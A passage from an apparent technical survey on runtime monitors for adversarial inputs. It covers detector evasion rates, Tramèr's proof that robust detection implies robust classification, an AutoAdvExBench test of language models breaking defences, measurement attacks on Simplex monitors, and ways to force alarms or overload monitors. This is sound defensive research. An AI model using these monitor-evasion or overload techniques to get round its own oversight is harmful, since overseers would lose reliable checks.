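In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also train on such attacks, but they leave the monitored model unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples designed to fool both the model and the verifier. At run time, the monitor flags an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the model chose. The monitor makes no probes and takes 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

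The evaluation used adversarial examples that had already fooled the model and measured how many also got past the verifier. The false-alarm rate was between 5% and 6% for all three image sets.

| Images | Got past, maximum norm, 8/255 | Got past, Euclidean norm, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 51% | 38% |

In the maximum norm, the verifier did about as well against two attack procedures it had not trained on as against the one it had. It also did much better than detectors based on the model's confidence when both were attacked directly. But it had trained only with the maximum norm, and it failed almost completely on two of the three image sets when the attacker used the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean test was severe, because it allowed a change of 3.0, six times the limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10 in that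 norm.

These figures are a more realistic guide to current detectors than the rates above 95% from tests where the attacker didn't know about the detector. Even with a detector trained for the purpose, more than half of the successful attacks went undetected.

Adaptive attacks may also become easier to develop. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defences by themselves. The model can receive the defence's code, the research paper and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit. If models do this well, designers can no longer assume a monitor is too obscure for anyone to study.

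### If a detector is robust, a classifier can be too

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that anyone who had a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. This is a more basic reason to doubt strong detection claims than the repeated failures, which might just reflect poor testing.

A detector here means a classifier that can also flag an input instead of answering. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or flags the input. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers:

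1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which an attacker may have altered.
2. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
3. If the detector flags x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
4. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The new classifier gives the correct label whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. To see why, suppose it gave a wrong label to x̂. There are only three ways this could happen:

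- The detector accepted x̂ with a wrong label. But x̂ is within ε of x, so a robust detector can't do this.
- The search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, x′ is at most ε from x. A robust detector can't give it a wrong label either.
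- The search found nothing. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, and a robust detector accepts x.

The classifier from the opening example, with the score 3a + 4b − 5, illustrates the search. Suppose the detector is an exact monitor with a radius of 0.5. It accepts the point (1.2, 1.1) as "positive" because the score is 3 and the distance to the boundary is 0.6. Every point within a distance of 1 from (1.2, 1.1) is either "positive" or flagged, so the detector is robust there at ε = 1.

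An attacker now moves the point by 0.5, to (0.9, 0.7). The new point is only 0.1 from the boundary, so the detector flags it. A search within 0.5 of the new point can reach (1.2, 1.1), which the detector accepts as "positive". Every point it accepts as "negative" is more than 0.6 away, so the search can't return the wrong label.

Codes that protect messages from transmission errors follow the same relation, in that they can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid groups are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid group.

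### Why the construction is useful although nobody would run it

The third step requires searching all the inputs near x̂, which is a very hard optimisation problem for a deep network. A heuristic search might find nothing even when an accepted input exists. Tramèr therefore doesn't propose the construction as a practical classifier.

The construction is useful for checking published claims. It uses the finished detector as it is and needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training against attacks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy is lower on new ones. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

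To make the comparison, Tramèr calculates a minimum robust accuracy from the detector's published figures:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − ordinary errors − false alarms − missed attacks.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a 5% error rate on ordinary inputs, a 20% false-alarm rate and a 19% missed-attack rate at a Euclidean distance of 4. These rates imply that the detector has at least 56% robust accuracy at that distance, which in turn implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best real classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

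For MNIST, the same team reported good results against changes of up to 8.9. This is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often substitute another digit. No detector could reliably flag the substitution, because the new image would be an ordinary digit.

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr reviewed, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best then available, though by widely varying margins. Feature squeezing implied a robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Yu and colleagues' detector implied only 7%, compared with 5%, so the check gives little reason to doubt that detector.

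Classifiers have improved since 2022, but some discrepancies remain. The results for a detector by Lee and colleagues (2018) implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 10/255, while RobustBench's current leader scores 73.71% at the smaller radius of 8/255.

Tramèr's check shows that nobody should expect the detection rates reported in the 14 papers to hold against adaptive attackers. It doesn't prove that any particular claim is false. Most of the papers measured detection only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those figures as if they were claims about every possible attack. The original figures may be accurate for attackers who don't know about the detector.

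A 0% attack success rate, like the one Zhao and colleagues report, isn't enough by itself for this comparison. Suppose their model misclassified 15% of ordinary images, the detector wrongly flagged another 10%, and the radius was 8/255. The implied robust accuracy would be 75%, below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at half that radius, so the claim could be true without any breakthrough.

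### What the reverse construction says about monitors

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector is an adversarial runtime monitor that runs an exact attack of radius ε/2, as Counter-Attack does.

The monitor therefore doubles the protected distance, but only for images on which the model was already robust, and it withholds the fragile answers.

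Certified results closely match this factor of two. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector by a different team has 37% at 8/255.

The argument applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for a sticker placed on an object, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. The result therefore doesn't show how hard it is to detect stickers on road signs.

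### When the attacker controls what the monitor measures

The attacks described so far change the model's input by a limited amount. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers an attacker who can set some of the monitor's measurements to any value. In the mobile phone network it studies, a learned controller makes decisions, and a Simplex monitor switches to a simpler controller when the network nears an unsafe state. Many of the measurements come from users' phones.

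An attacker may not need to falsify anything. A phone's owner can deliberately cause a poor connection, which the phone then reports accurately. Checking the report's authenticity doesn't help, because the report is genuine.

Al-Eryani proves when such a monitor can still work, assuming noise-free measurements. If the attacker controls q measurement channels, the monitor can keep the network safe without needless interruptions only if the channels left after removing any 2q of them are enough to determine whether the state is safe. For example, suppose two thermometers measure the same machine, which must stay below 80 degrees, and an attacker controls one of them. If they read 60 and 90, the monitor can't tell which is right. A third thermometer, which the attacker doesn't control, would match the correct reading, so the monitor needs at least three channels when one is corrupted.

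When the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe situation and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, and better detection software can't tell them apart. The monitor must either interrupt a system that is working safely or miss one that is unsafe. A cautious monitor can consider every state that fits the measurements and switch to the simpler controller if any of them is unsafe. This preserves safety, but the simpler controller takes over more often.

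Measurements that the attacker can't influence help most. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted counters inside the base station let the monitor tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two. Even so, an attacker who can push the real state close to the safety limit can trigger the switch at will.

A monitor that checks an image classifier usually has only one channel, the image itself. It makes all its probes from that image, so even a thousand probes provide no independent measurement. If an attacker replaces a picture of a stop sign with a clear picture of a speed-limit sign, the model's answer will be stable and the monitor will accept it. Al-Eryani similarly concludes that monitors that judge software agents only by their messages can't tolerate even one corrupted channel.

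### Forcing flags and overloading the monitor

An attacker may want the monitor to raise an alarm, for example if the fallback is to stop a car or send a case to a person. This is easier than getting a wrong answer accepted, because the attacker only has to move the input near the decision boundary, without crossing it. Suppose an exact monitor has a radius of 0.5 and an input lies 0.9 from the boundary. The monitor accepts the answer for this input, but if the attacker moves the input 0.5 towards the boundary, it is only 0.4 away and the monitor flags it.

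An attacker could also slow the system down by triggering its slowest checks. SelfChecker++, for example, generates a replacement image only after an alarm, so an attacker who triggered an alarm with every input could make it take about seven times as long.

Monitors that save their slowest checks for doubtful inputs are especially vulnerable. In the earlier camera example, the monitor needed to run its 150-millisecond attack on only a fifth of the frames. If an attacker makes every frame look doubtful, the monitor has to run it on all of them. A new frame still arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the monitor can finish checking only about 22% of them.

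A deadline stops the queue from growing, but designers still have to decide what happens to the unchecked frames. If the system flags them, the attacker can force it into its fallback, and if it accepts them, the attacker gets most inputs past the monitor without having to evade it. An online service can limit how many computationally heavy checks each customer triggers, but this doesn't work for a camera on a public road, because its inputs don't come from customers.
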